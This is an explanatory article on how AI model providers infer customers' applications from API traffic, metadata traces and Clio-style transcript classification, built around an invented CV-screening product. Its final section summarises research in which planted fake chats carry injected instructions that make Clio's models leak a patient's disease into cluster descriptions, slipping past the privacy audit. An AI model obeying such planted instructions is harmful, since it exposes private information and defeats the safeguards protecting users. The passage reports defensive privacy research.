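# Inferring what has been built on a foundation model from its API traffic

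## What a model provider receives and what stays hidden

A foundation model is a large AI model that can do many different tasks, such as translating a contract, writing code or grading an essay. The companies that develop the most capable ones, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers build products that send requests to the model and get responses back. The model provider, the company that develops the model and runs the API, can record the account, time and amount of text for each request, as well as the text itself if it keeps it. These records are its telemetry. The finished product usually runs on somebody else's computers, which the provider cannot inspect. Application inference is the attempt to work out from telemetry what a customer has built, for whom, and with what consequences.

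### From the provider to the person at the screen

Suppose a software firm sells a CV-screening product. The firm wrote the product's code, but it uses a foundation model, which it rents through an API, to assess each CV. The firm is the integrator, the organisation that calls the API and builds something on it. One of its customers is a haulage company with 300 applications for a warehouse manager's job. The haulage company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the finished system in its work. The term "deployer" comes from the EU's AI Act, which places legal duties on deployers. A recruiter at the haulage company is the end user.

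The applicants are not part of the chain, although their CVs make up most of the text that reaches the provider and they have the most to lose. Some chains have fewer links. If the haulage company had built its own screening tool, it would be both integrator and deployer.

Providers care how their models are ultimately used because they test a model before release on the tasks they expect people to bring, and their safety assessment depends on those expectations. Testing whether a model gives sensible career advice, which a reader can ignore, is poor evidence about whether it gives lower scores to applicants with employment gaps when those scores decide who gets an interview. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues more generally that behaviour in a deployment depends on the model, the user and the product together, so tests before release cannot fully describe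 it. Someone has to check whether the model is used as the tests assumed, and the provider can start with the traffic it already receives.

### One request, field by field

Here is an invented request from the CV-screening product, in simplified notation. The fields follow *Create a Message*, Anthropic's technical reference for requests to its Claude models.

```
API key:     (the software firm's secret key)
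model:       claude-haiku-5-5
max_tokens:  500
system:      You help recruiters assess job applications. Compare
             the CV with the job description. Score the fit from
             0 to 100, give two reasons, then call save_score.
tools:       save_score: "Store the score for one application."
             inputs: application_id, score, reasons
messages:    Job: warehouse manager, five years' experience, ...
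             Application 20417. CV: ...
user_id:     9c1f4e07...
```

**Key and account.** Anthropic's sample call sends the API key in a header, outside the request body. The key links the request to an account, and so to the firm's sign-up details and whoever pays the bill. An account can contain several workspaces, so a firm that keeps one per product shows the provider roughly what products it has, probably without thinking about it.

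**Model.** Anthropic describes Haiku 5.5 as its fastest model, for high-volume work in real time. That suits a firm with thousands of CVs to process, but it would also suit a great many other firms.

The **system prompt** contains the standing instructions that set the model's role and limits. In the example, the firm sends the same instructions with every CV, and they come close to a product description. But the field is optional free text, so a developer can leave it empty and put the instructions in the messages.

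**Messages** contain the material for the model to work on, which here is the job description and one CV. They can also contain images, such as a scanned CV.

**Tool definitions.** A tool is a function that the model may ask the integrator's software to run. Its definition consists of a name, a description (optional, but strongly recommended) and an input schema, a formal list of the values the function takes. When the model calls the tool, its response contains the name and the filled-in values, such as application 20417, score 71 and two reasons. The firm's software can then use those values in any way. The provider never receives the function's code, and there may be no function. Anthropic points out that integrators can also define a tool just to make the model produce output in a fixed structure. The provider therefore can't tell from a definition that reads "store the score" whether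 the software stores anything.

**Tool results.** After running a function, the integrator can send the output back in a later message. A result such as "saved; 212 of 300 applications scored" would reveal the size of the batch. The integrator could also send only "ok", or send nothing after the tool call. Some tools, such as web search, can run on the provider's side, in which case the provider doesn't have to rely on the integrator's account of what happened.

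The **user identifier** is also optional. Anthropic asks for an opaque string, such as a hash (a scrambled code computed from the original), and tells integrators to leave out names, email addresses and phone numbers. It may use the string to help detect abuse. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, an equivalent called the safety identifier for products where individuals interact with a model. Such a string lets the provider group one person's requests without learning who the person is. However, it may not represent a person. The CV firm might send one code per recruiter, one per employer or, through careless programming, a new one for each application.

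**Time and token counts.** The provider, not the integrator, generates these. It logs when each request arrives and counts the tokens, which are the words and word fragments that models process and providers bill for. The response includes separate counts for input, output, "thinking" (text the model generates before its answer) and input read from a cache, a temporary store that saves the provider from reprocessing the same opening text. For the CV product, a provider might record 2,900 input tokens, 1,100 of them from the cache because the instructions and job description repeat, and 90 output tokens.

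The provider directly observes the time, the token counts, the key and the model's output. The integrator writes the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the user identifier and the tool results, and the API does not check whether they are true. They are still useful evidence, because the instructions steer the model and a firm that misdescribes the task in them will tend to get worse answers. But this gives the firm a reason to be accurate only about what the model needs to do the job, and a model can score a CV well without being told who will read the score.

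This applies to more than one company. OpenAI's *Create a model response* uses input items with roles instead of messages, and gives instructions in the "developer" or "system" role precedence over those in the "user" role. A provider reading such a request would still find the same kinds of evidence.

### Who keeps the conversation

The example is a single exchange in which one CV goes in and one score comes out. Chat products work differently, which affects how much of a conversation any one request reveals.

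Most chat-style APIs began as stateless services, in which the model has no access to earlier requests and the integrator resends the whole history each time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* still describes this as the default. If the recruiter asks why application 20417 scored only 71, and then asks two more questions, the last request contains the CV, the score and everything said since. A provider can therefore read the integrator's version of the whole conversation from that request alone. The integrator may have trimmed or summarised earlier replies, or written them itself.

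Some providers now offer to store the conversation history. OpenAI recommends its Responses API over the older Chat Completions, where the integrator has to manage the history. A request to the Responses API can refer to the previous response by its ID or belong to a conversation object with a lasting identifier. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days unless the integrator switches storage off, but conversation objects have no such time limit. Google recommends its *Interactions API* for all new projects. It also keeps history on the server unless the integrator opts out, and the older stateless interface remains available. Anthropic has a more cautious version in beta, in which a message thread expires five minutes after its last request and is deleted within an hour of last use.

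Stored state gives the provider an explicit link from one request to the next. Without it, the provider has to link requests by matching their text or timing, and Anthropic reports having no reliable way to group independent API requests into sessions, each covering one conversation or one agent's run. Stored state would do little to help link the screening product's requests, because its 300 CVs are sent as 300 separate requests with no conversation to store. Those requests share a job description and an API key.

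### Five questions about the same request

"What is this customer doing?" contains at least five questions, and the evidence thins out from one to the next.

| Question | Fields that bear on it | Answer for the CV example |
|---|---|---|
| What task is this request? | System prompt, messages, tool definitions, model output | Scoring one CV against one job |
| What application sent it? | The same fields, compared across many requests | Probably a screening product |
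| Which organisation runs the application? | Key, account, workspace, any customer profile | The software firm holds the account; the employer may be invisible |
| Who are the end users? | User identifier, hints in the text | Recruiters, if the system prompt is accurate |
| What happens to the output? | None directly; tool names and results may hint | Unknown |

The task is the easy part to infer. Anyone who read the invented request could tell that it is for scoring a job application, whatever the firm's motives.

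The application is harder to infer than the task, because different products can generate the same task. A university group testing the model for bias might send made-up CVs under a copied system prompt. A coaching service might score a jobseeker's own CV to show how an employer's software would rate it. In both cases, nobody misses out on a job because of a low score. Thousands of CVs scored against hundreds of realistic vacancies look more like a screening business than an experiment, but that evidence isn't conclusive. Anthropic acknowledges that its own labels for individual tool calls don't distinguish real use from tests.

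The key reliably identifies the organisation that holds the account, which here is the software firm. The haulage company appears only if its name is in the job description or the firm chooses to supply it. The firm can now do so through Anthropic's *User Profiles*, a beta feature that lets an integrator register an end customer and attach the profile's ID to each request it makes on that customer's behalf. According to Anthropic's *Create User Profile*, a profile can hold a name, a country, an entity type such as "business", a hashed email address and the date the customer signed up. It also distinguishes an individual user of the integrator's product from a company to which the integrator resells access. The haulage company fits neither description neatly, because it is a business that uses the product and does not buy raw model access. Nearly all of these details are optional, and Anthropic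 does not verify the ones the integrator states about its customer.

The provider sees pseudonyms for end users and circumstantial evidence about who they are. The system prompt mentions recruiters. Requests clustered in office hours would fit with that, while a single burst at two in the morning would suggest an unattended scheduled job. Neither pattern shows whether the user is a trained recruiter, a line manager or a temp.

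The provider may not be able to tell from the requests how the product uses the model's output. In one version of the product, the recruiter sees a ranked list but opens every CV anyway. In another, the recruiter sees only the top twenty. In a third, the software emails a rejection overnight to everyone who scored below 50. All three could send identical requests, because the firm's own code creates the list, applies the cut-off and sends the email after the model has finished.

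This problem is general because of how such applications are built. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical application built on a large language model (LLM) into eight stages. The user gives a prompt to the client software, which looks up the available tools and sends a combined prompt to the model. The model returns an intermediate response and a plan for using tools. The client runs the tools, assembles a final prompt, obtains the final response and delivers it to the user. The provider takes part only when text enters or leaves the model. It has no part in delivery, and the recruiter's decision comes after the last of the eight stages.

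Anthropic describes the same blind spot as a provider. It cannot determine whether anyone executes a financial trade that its model orders, and an agent (a model equipped with tools to take actions) that looks autonomous in the traffic may have a human reviewing its work later. Traffic can also suggest more human review than takes place. A developer might write "a recruiter reviews every score" in the system prompt, intending it to be true, while the recruiter approves the whole list with one click. OpenAI advises developers to have a human review outputs before use, especially in high-stakes domains, but a request won't necessarily show whether they do.

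Tool names can narrow the possibilities. A tool called `send_rejection` would strongly suggest that the application sends rejections itself, though the function behind it might only put a draft in the recruiter's queue. An integrator could also tell the provider how the output is used. Anthropic, for example, lets integrators attach free-form notes to a customer profile, which could include "human review: yes". The provider would have no way to check such a note against the traffic.

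### Scoring an inference

To judge how well a method answers these questions, an evaluator needs ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what each application is, and a few standard measures. Suppose 20 of a provider's 200 customers sell CV-screening products, and a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) flags 25 customers, 15 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged customers that are correct, is 15/25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of real cases it found, is 15/20, or 75%. Its F1, the harmonic mean of the two (2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)), is about 0.67. Accuracy, the share of all customers classified correctly, would mislead here, because a classifier that flagged nobody would be right about 180 of the 200 customers, or 90%, without finding a single CV-screening firm.

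## What request metadata reveals without reading any text

A provider that deletes every prompt still keeps a record of each request, for billing and for running its servers. This request metadata usually includes the time, the account, the model, the token counts and the delay before the response, but none of the text.

Most public knowledge of such records comes from computer scientists who want to serve models faster and more cheaply. They care about when requests arrive and how long they are, so they tend to mention what customers have built only in passing. But they have had access to billions of real requests, which few other outsiders have.

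### Three large traces

A trace is a log of real requests that researchers can study or replay. The longest comes from Chutes, a platform that runs openly available models, such as DeepSeek's, and models its customers upload. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) released a year of the platform's traffic, from April 2025 to April 2026. The average request had about 5,800 input tokens and 410 output tokens.

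*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied four months of traffic on Alibaba's cloud and split some of it by client. A client could be a single end user or an application with many users, such as a chatbot. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed four months of requests to a global marketplace for models. Its records have no user identifiers, so they can't show which requests came from the same customer.

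| Trace | Requests | Models | Main fields | Customer identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes (Nixon and colleagues) | 6.12 billion | 9,174 | Start and end times, model, server, input, output and cached tokens, delay before first token | Yes: 314,970 pseudonymous users |
| ServeGen (Xiang and colleagues) | 3.54 billion | 12 | Arrival and execution times, input and output lengths, sanitised data on chat histories and media | Yes, by client |
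| FineServe (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.48 billion | Over 50 | Arrival time, model, input and output lengths | No |

### When requests arrive

A provider can decide where to look first from request volume alone. For one small Alibaba model, Xiang and colleagues found that 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. Such a provider could account for most of its traffic by asking 29 customers what they had built. It might still miss the CV-screening firm, since a product can affect many people's job prospects without sending many requests.

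Burstiness is informative because programs can send requests much faster than people can type. The usual measure is the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by their mean. Perfectly regular requests score 0, and requests that arrive independently at random score about 1. If the CV-screening product sent 300 CVs half a second apart every evening and nothing else, it would score about 17. The same product would score much closer to 1 if the firm's software sent each CV as the applicant submitted it.

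Xiang and colleagues found that requests to a role-playing model on Alibaba's cloud stayed free of bursts for the whole day they examined, while requests to a large general-purpose model came in bursts for two days and then settled down. They think people reached the role-playing model through chatbots, and that the general-purpose traffic probably included programs submitting batches. Their explanation is plausible. An extreme burst almost certainly comes from a program, but smooth traffic could come from thousands of people chatting or from one program that spaces out its requests to stay under a rate limit.

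Over 48 hours, the small model's largest clients also kept mostly the same burstiness and typical lengths, although their request rates rose and fell. A provider could therefore treat a lasting change in an account's pattern as a hint that the customer has launched something new.

Daily and weekly rhythms suggest whether people are waiting for the responses. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured traffic through AI Ping, a service that routes requests to different model hosts. Requests peaked between three and four in the afternoon, Beijing time. The researchers attribute much of the weekday peak to batch jobs and automated workflows. Between nine and eleven at night, the number of active users rose again without a matching rise in requests, which they interpret as a sign of people using models interactively.

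A rhythm is easier to interpret if the provider knows where the users are. About 89% of the AI Ping requests came from within China, but the researchers warn that this location may reflect the account's region or the network route rather than where the end user is. For the CV firm, a burst at two in the morning Dublin time might come from a recruiter in Singapore starting work rather than from a scheduled job.

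### How long the requests and responses are

The ratio of input to output helps identify a task because some tasks need a lot of reading and little writing. The clearest case is coding agents, which read files and run commands to complete programming tasks. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex. The median model call read about 119,000 tokens of earlier context from the cache, took in 875 new tokens and produced 214. A CV-scoring request with 2,900 input tokens has far less input.

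Timing separates coding agents from chat too. *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026) examined a smaller set of Claude Code sessions and found a median ratio of 20 requests triggered by a finished tool to one triggered by a person. The ratio of input to output tokens was about 21 times that of ordinary chat. Both studies measured traffic from a known product, so they are better evidence than a guess from traffic alone. The developers they studied were mostly researchers, though, and other programmers may work differently.

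The Chutes evidence is weaker on this point. Nixon and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3.2 as mainly a chat and role-play model on the platform, and MiniMax-M2.5 as heavily used for coding and agents. MiniMax's longer inputs and shorter outputs fit that description but can't confirm it, because the trace doesn't record what people used either model for.

Token lengths are much worse at identifying the subject of a request. To compare request lengths across tasks, Zhang and colleagues sorted 100,000 FineServe requests into ten types of task, such as law, health and programming. They had to process the text to do this. Following a usage study of the marketplace OpenRouter, they ran a commercial text classifier on 20,000 prompts, then trained their own classifier on the results.

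Input lengths differed between groups of tasks. The length distributions for programming and commerce each had one broad hump, while those for writing, entertainment and role-play covered a wide range. Law, science, finance, health and social conversation all had sharp spikes at particular lengths, with the remaining requests spread thinly across other lengths. Output lengths barely differed across the ten tasks, with most responses under 300 tokens. So a provider might use length to separate some legal requests from some creative writing, but would struggle to separate legal requests from medical ones. This comparison depends on machine-assigned task labels, and the researchers did not test how often length alone predicts the right task.

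The AI Ping study had a similar result. News tasks stood out because they had long inputs and short outputs, but professional services, translation, education and technology development clustered together.

### Which text repeats

Cache records can show that requests repeat text without showing the text itself. The provider logs how many tokens of a request's opening text, known as the prefix, it had already processed. The match with an earlier request has to start at the first token, so if a developer puts the application number before the job description, the provider can reuse little from the cache, even though the job description is identical in every request.

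Companies' programs often send the same instructions with every request. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared a day of API traffic on Alibaba's cloud with a day of traffic from Alibaba's own chatbot and similar services. Single-turn requests produced 97% of the cache reuse in the API traffic, mainly because programs kept sending the same system prompt. In the API traffic, 80% of reuse came within 10 seconds. In the chat traffic, 80% came within 10 minutes, because people read a reply before answering it. The paper gives document translation and the sorting of customer requests as typical API jobs.

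*WAKMan* (2026), a paper on managing such caches, describes this pattern as a fixed prompt followed by a unique payload. The CV product fits that description well, with each CV as the payload.

The amount of reuse doesn't identify a product unless its source is also known, though. Chen, Waddington and colleagues (2026), in *The Storage View of KV Cache*, replayed public datasets to measure how much text an unlimited cache could reuse. The figure was 71% for a set of questions about documents, mostly because different sessions retrieved the same documents. It was 74% for a set of ordinary chats, mostly because each conversation repeated its own history. A provider that saw only these percentages could not tell the two products apart without also knowing which requests belonged to the same session.

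The Chutes trace had no session identifiers, so Nixon and colleagues reconstructed conversations from token counts. For each request, they took the same user's previous ten requests and kept those to the same model and endpoint (the API address that handles the request). A follow-up has to contain the whole earlier exchange, so the earlier input and output together must be shorter than the new input. If several earlier requests qualified, they picked the one whose combined length was closest to that of the new input.

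This is a clever rule for simulating a cache, its intended purpose, but it could badly mislead someone trying to identify products. Suppose the CV firm sends a request with 2,900 input tokens and gets 90 back, then sends another with 3,050. The first exchange totals 2,990 tokens, which is less than 3,050, so the rule could join two strangers' job applications into one conversation. The cached-token count would help catch the mistake, because a real follow-up would usually reuse nearly all of the earlier exchange, while the second CV request would reuse only 1,100 tokens. Nixon and colleagues deliberately left that count out so that the existing cache's behaviour would not affect their simulation.

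Wang, Han and colleagues found that repetition across accounts is rare, which suggests that most customers write their own system prompts. Coding agents are an exception. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions from the same agent framework, such as Claude Code or OpenClaw, open with a shared template. A provider that recognised the template could identify the framework, but would not know what people were using it to build.

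### How many models an account uses

Most Chutes users sent few requests and used few models, but a small number sent many requests to a wide range of models. Nixon and colleagues say these accounts "may correspond to" automated applications, proxies, agents or routers (software that chooses a model for each request). The reasoning is that a person or a simple product seldom needs dozens of models, while a service that resells access or compares models does.

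Nixon and colleagues illustrate the range of usage with two heavy users. One kept returning to a small set of models for 30 days. The other mostly used a few models but briefly tried many more, which could be a router changing its choices or a developer running a comparison. They have no labels showing which it was, so nobody can calculate the precision or recall of such guesses.

The number of accounts is also an unreliable measure of the number of products. On one popular Chutes model, many users became active at about the same time, and the researchers suggest that some may have been related accounts splitting traffic to stay within platform limits. Conversely, a single reseller's account can carry requests from hundreds of products.

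A model's name occasionally reveals what has been built on it. The FineServe list includes two models whose names end in "SpicyChat", which looks like the name of a product. More than half of the models in the Chutes trace were private ones that individual users had deployed. A provider would learn more from a descriptive name such as "cv-ranker-v3" than from a year of token counts, but customers may not choose descriptive names.

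### The CV-screening product in numbers

If the CV firm processed each vacancy's applications in one batch, the provider would see a single account send a burst of 300 requests to one small model on a weekday evening. Each request would have about the same token counts as the sample request (2,900 in, 90 out), and none would build on an earlier one.

The cached token count would drop when the firm moved to its next vacancy, because the first request would share only the general instructions with earlier ones. The count would return to its usual level as requests began to repeat the new job description. If its cache stored such short prefixes, the provider could use these drops to estimate the number of vacancies and the number of applicants for each, but it would already have to know that the firm was filling vacancies.

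Here are some other invented products that could leave the same record:

| Product | Text that repeats | New text in each request | If the score is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV screening | Instructions and job description | One CV | Someone may lose an interview |
| Practice-essay marking | Instructions and marking scheme | One essay | A pupil gets unhelpful feedback |
| Insurance claim sorting | Instructions and policy terms | One claim | Someone may wait longer for money |
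| Podcast recommendations | Instructions and listener profile | One episode summary | Someone skips a good episode |

All four read a medium-length document, compare it with a fixed text and return a short judgement. The essay marker would even show the same drop in cached tokens whenever a teacher set a new assignment. A second month of traffic would not help much, because it would contain the same numbers.

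The record doesn't look like traffic from a coding agent, whose context would keep growing, or from a chatbot, whose users would pause to read. A provider could reasonably label the account "automated processing of single documents, short output". This label is useful for planning server capacity and could help the provider choose accounts for closer inspection, but it leaves out the sector, the end user and the stakes.

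### Whether the patterns carry over

Even the broad categories need checking on each platform. Chutes traffic had a clear daily and weekly cycle, peaking on weekday afternoons and evenings in UTC. FineServe's volume had no pronounced daily cycle, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its worldwide customers. Even within Alibaba, the concentration of requests among clients varied by model. The top 10 of 25,913 clients sent only half the requests to one reasoning model, whereas 29 clients sent most of the requests to the small model.

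None of the three traces covers Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google's API, and those companies' customers may differ from people who choose cheap, openly available models. Li and colleagues likewise warn that the users and tasks in their own sample may not match those of the wider market.

Patterns also change over time. On Chutes, the median output fell from a few hundred tokens early in the year to fewer than 100 near the end. If a provider had started in spring to label 90-token responses as automated scoring based on length alone, it would have given that label to more than half of the platform's requests by the following April.

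## What providers learn by classifying prompts and transcripts

A person could read ten of the CV firm's requests and tell them apart from essay marking or insurance claims. But a large provider receives far more text than its staff could read, and most customers would not want the staff to read it. Several providers therefore use language models to read the text and give analysts only summary categories. The best-documented system is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights.

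### From raw text to categories

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, set out the method, which they first used on conversations with the Claude.ai chatbot. On the CV product's requests, it would work like this:

1. A small model answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Anthropic calls each answer a facet. For one CV, the facet might be "score a job application against a job description". Ordinary code computes simpler facets, such as the number of turns.
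2. The same model has instructions to leave out private details, so the applicant's name and address should disappear at this point.
3. Another model converts each facet into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into a preset number of clusters. It starts with provisional cluster centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until little changes. Every conversation ends up in exactly one cluster.
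4. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A larger model receives a sample from each remaining cluster, along with contrasting examples from other clusters, and writes a title and a short description. It also has instructions to omit private information.
6. A model grades each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2.
7. Clio groups the surviving clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen categories and work down to thousands.

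Classifying 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so providers can afford to classify traffic on a large scale. In Anthropic's own test on synthetic chats, topic classification was 94% accurate.

Clustering can expose activity that no single conversation would reveal. Tamkin and colleagues found a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines, and Anthropic banned it. When enforcing its rules, the company can evidently trace a suspicious cluster to the accounts behind it, but in research use, analysts see only the clusters. Clio's definition of private information also covers small organisations, such as a business with 15 staff, so a cluster description that identified the CV firm would count as a failure.

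### What Anthropic found in its API traffic

The 2024 study left out all business customers, including everyone who used the API. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* extended the method to API traffic in September 2025. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) sampled 1 million requests and responses from August 2025, drawn from customers who made up about half the usage of Anthropic's own API. They matched each one to a task in O*NET, a US government database of occupations and the tasks they involve, and separately used clustering to derive categories from the data.

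About 44% of the API sample matched tasks typical of computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 36% on Claude.ai. Office and administrative tasks came second, at roughly 10%. Education made up about 4%, compared with 12% on Claude.ai. The 15 largest clusters covered around half the traffic, and most concerned software. The largest, at 6.1%, was resolving technical problems in software development. Marketing and other professional writing made up 4.7%.

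Appel and colleagues also sorted the transcripts by how the person and the model divided the work. "Automation" means the user hands over a whole task or only gives feedback as the model works. "Augmentation" means the user learns, checks their own work or refines something together with the model. They found automation in 77% of API transcripts and augmentation in 12%, while Claude.ai transcripts were split almost evenly between the two.

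The 77% describes the exchange of text, not the share of decisions made without a person. The CV request would count as automation even if a recruiter opened every CV afterwards. Appel and colleagues write that API output flows directly to end users or other software, but they infer this from how APIs usually work. Each record also contained only one request and its response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so any later corrections would be missing.

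Three editions followed in 2026. In *Economic primitives*, which used data from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) classified 46% of API traffic as computer and mathematical tasks and 13% as office and administrative tasks. The office share had risen, which Anthropic interpreted as a sign that businesses were automating email, document processing and scheduling. The ten most common tasks made up 32% of records, up from 28% in August, and one record in ten involved fixing software errors.

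*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the top ten tasks had risen to 33% of API traffic by February 2026. Sales outreach, including researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, had at least doubled its share in three months, as had trading, including monitoring markets and proposing investments. These figures give useful early notice of where API use is growing, although "proposing investments" could describe a tool for professional traders, a hobbyist's script or an app for novices.

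The February sample also shows how one product can skew the results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had grown to a large share of the sampled API traffic. It splits a programming job into many small API calls, which Clio labels as distinct tasks. One developer might therefore produce hundreds of records in an afternoon, while the CV firm produces one per applicant. The automation share of API traffic fell sharply in the same edition. Developers steering Claude Code could have caused much of that fall, even if no other company changed its product.

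In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) moved from week-long samples to continuous ones, began publishing monthly API figures, and added a classifier that sorts what Claude produces into more than 30 types, such as a report, an email or an app. The company said that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used AI, because more sessions were long-running agent tasks. It also began surveying users, citing the limits of usage data. The survey linked about 9,700 respondents to their use of Anthropic's own products, so it couldn't show what API customers had built.

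### What OpenRouter's figures measure

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one API. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed metadata covering more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic. Its evidence about what people were doing is much thinner, because OpenRouter ran a Google text classifier on only about 0.25% of prompts and gave the researchers only the labels.

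Programming accounted for more than half of all tokens by late 2025. The researchers put its share at only 11% in early 2025, but they say consistent labelling began in May, so the 11% figure is doubtful. Among openly available models, roleplay was the largest category, at about 52% of tokens.

| | Anthropic's API study (Appel and colleagues) | OpenRouter study (Aubakirova and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
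| Text classified | 1 million requests with responses | First 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts |
| Categories | O*NET tasks, plus clusters found in the data | A fixed Google list, regrouped by the researchers |
| Main unit for usage shares | Requests | Tokens |
| Customers covered | A pool making up about half of usage | Users who shared data in return for a discount |
| Location | Not published for the API | Billing location |

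Programming's share of traffic can depend heavily on whether a provider counts requests or tokens. Programming requests on OpenRouter often exceeded 20,000 input tokens, whereas the sample CV request and its response total about 3,000. If a platform handled one such programming request for every six CVs, programming would make up 14% of requests but about 53% of tokens. This may help explain why programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's tokens on OpenRouter, while computer and mathematical tasks made up less than half of the requests on Anthropic's own API. The two platforms also have different customers and categories, so neither figure shows what share of Claude-based products are coding tools.

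A classifier that reads only the first 1,000 characters bases its label on whatever comes first. If its input included the CV firm's system prompt, the excerpt would contain the instructions and part of the job description, but probably not the CV. This text might be enough to recognise recruitment. A coding agent's requests may open with a long standard template, so the classifier could label them "programming" even when the user had asked the agent to sort job applications.

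The fixed list of categories makes results comparable from week to week, but unexpected uses have to fit into it. Aubakirova and colleagues give the example of an interactive coding tutorial, which could count as either education or programming. Broad category names can also mislead, as about 80% of the tokens in "science" concerned machine learning and AI. None of the main categories is for recruitment, so CV screening could easily end up in "others", which the researchers leave out of most of their analysis.

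Opt-in sampling probably undercounts sensitive work, because a firm handling strangers' CVs has more reason to refuse a discount for sharing data than someone writing fantasy stories. Billing location, like the request locations in the AI Ping study, may not match where end users are, and Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that shared and third-party billing can place users in the wrong location. OpenRouter also keeps the labels separate from individual customers, so the researchers could not group one account's requests to work out what product they came from.

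### A task is not an application

In the September 2025 report, 1.9% of the sampled API requests, or about 19,000, fell into a cluster titled "Process and evaluate professional business and recruitment data". Appel and colleagues took this as evidence that companies use Claude to find staff. Some companies probably do, but the title would also fit very different products.

One might be the CV-screening product, which affects who gets a job and falls within an area that the EU's AI Act lists as high-risk. Another might tidy a company's payroll records before it moves to new software. An error could delay someone's wages, but the program doesn't choose between people, and the Act would not normally treat this kind of clerical work as high-risk. A third might look up the employers and job titles of likely customers for a sales team, where the main legal concerns would be privacy and marketing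 rules. A regulator could not tell from the title how many of the 19,000 requests assessed job applicants.

Appel and colleagues published this cluster at the broadest level of their categories, and narrower clusters beneath it might well separate CVs from sales leads. But even a cluster containing only requests to score a CV against a job description could mix the screening firm with the bias test and the coaching service described earlier, because all three give the model the same task.

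A task is what the model does with a piece of text, while an application also includes the people who use it, the software around the model and the consequences of the model's output.

Anthropic's June data shows that the product around a model can greatly affect how people use it. People who used Anthropic's chat and Cowork products to produce a blog post or article typically went through 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt, even though the requests were similar. On average, Anthropic rated Claude as having more freedom to make decisions in Claude Code, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of task. The difference remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. Anthropic could compare the products because it owns them and knows which one each session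 came from, but it has no equivalent record for its API customers' products.

The purpose of a task can be just as ambiguous. In the same data, 42% of conversations that produced a translation were for work and 44% were personal.

A provider could learn more about what a customer has built by giving up some of Clio's anonymity. For example, it could classify each request by whether it assesses a person for a job, then count the matches for each account. An account with thousands of matches across hundreds of vacancies may well be running a product that screens job applicants. Clio's published results do not show this, because they combine many customers' requests and remove the link to any one customer.

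### How minimum sizes hide rare products

For the Claude.ai results, Appel and colleagues published a request cluster only if it contained at least 500 conversations from at least 250 accounts. Suppose the same rule applied to the API, and 60 firms selling CV-screening products together sent 100,000 of the million sampled requests. A cluster containing only their requests would still not be published, because it would have only 60 accounts.

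API traffic is especially prone to this problem because a few customers can send most of it. Even if the 29 clients that dominated the small Alibaba model's traffic had all built the same kind of product, they would fall far short of 250 accounts.

The CV firms' requests might still appear in the results as part of a larger cluster about business documents. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company merges clusters that are too small to publish, so some published clusters combine distinct activities. This could explain why recruitment and business data share a title, although any broad heading might combine them.

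Anthropic treats the exposure of an identifiable company's unannounced product plans as a harm to prevent, much like the exposure of a person's illness. This is reasonable from a customer's point of view, but it means that when Clio works as intended, its published output doesn't reveal which company built what. Even the type of product is hard to identify from that output if only a handful of firms make it, however many people it affects.

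### Whether private details stay private

Several of Clio's protections depend on models following instructions to leave things out. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could defeat these protections. They ran a local copy of Clio on 1,000 public chats plus a synthetic chat about an invented patient. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease.

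The attacker planted fake chats that resembled the patient's, so that the clustering step would put them in the same cluster and the cluster would reach the minimum size. The fake chats also contained instructions designed to make Clio's models include the disease in the cluster description. Requiring a minimum number of accounts offers little protection against this attack, because one person can open many accounts.

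Annamalai and colleagues repeated the test with 100 invented patients. In the worst case, when Qwen models ran the pipeline, the attacker could confidently extract the disease for about 65% of them and was almost always right. Claude models, for which Clio's prompts were written, leaked less. With those models, an attacker who named a disease only when it appeared in a matching description named one for 17 patients, correctly each time. An attacker who also guessed when nothing had leaked got 39 right, compared with 22 for guessing from the known facts alone.

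The attack became much harder with more data. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, it succeeded for only 2% of patients, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. In a separate test on the smaller dataset, the automated privacy audit failed to flag any of 163 cluster descriptions that had leaked a disease, and gave more than half of them the top privacy grade.

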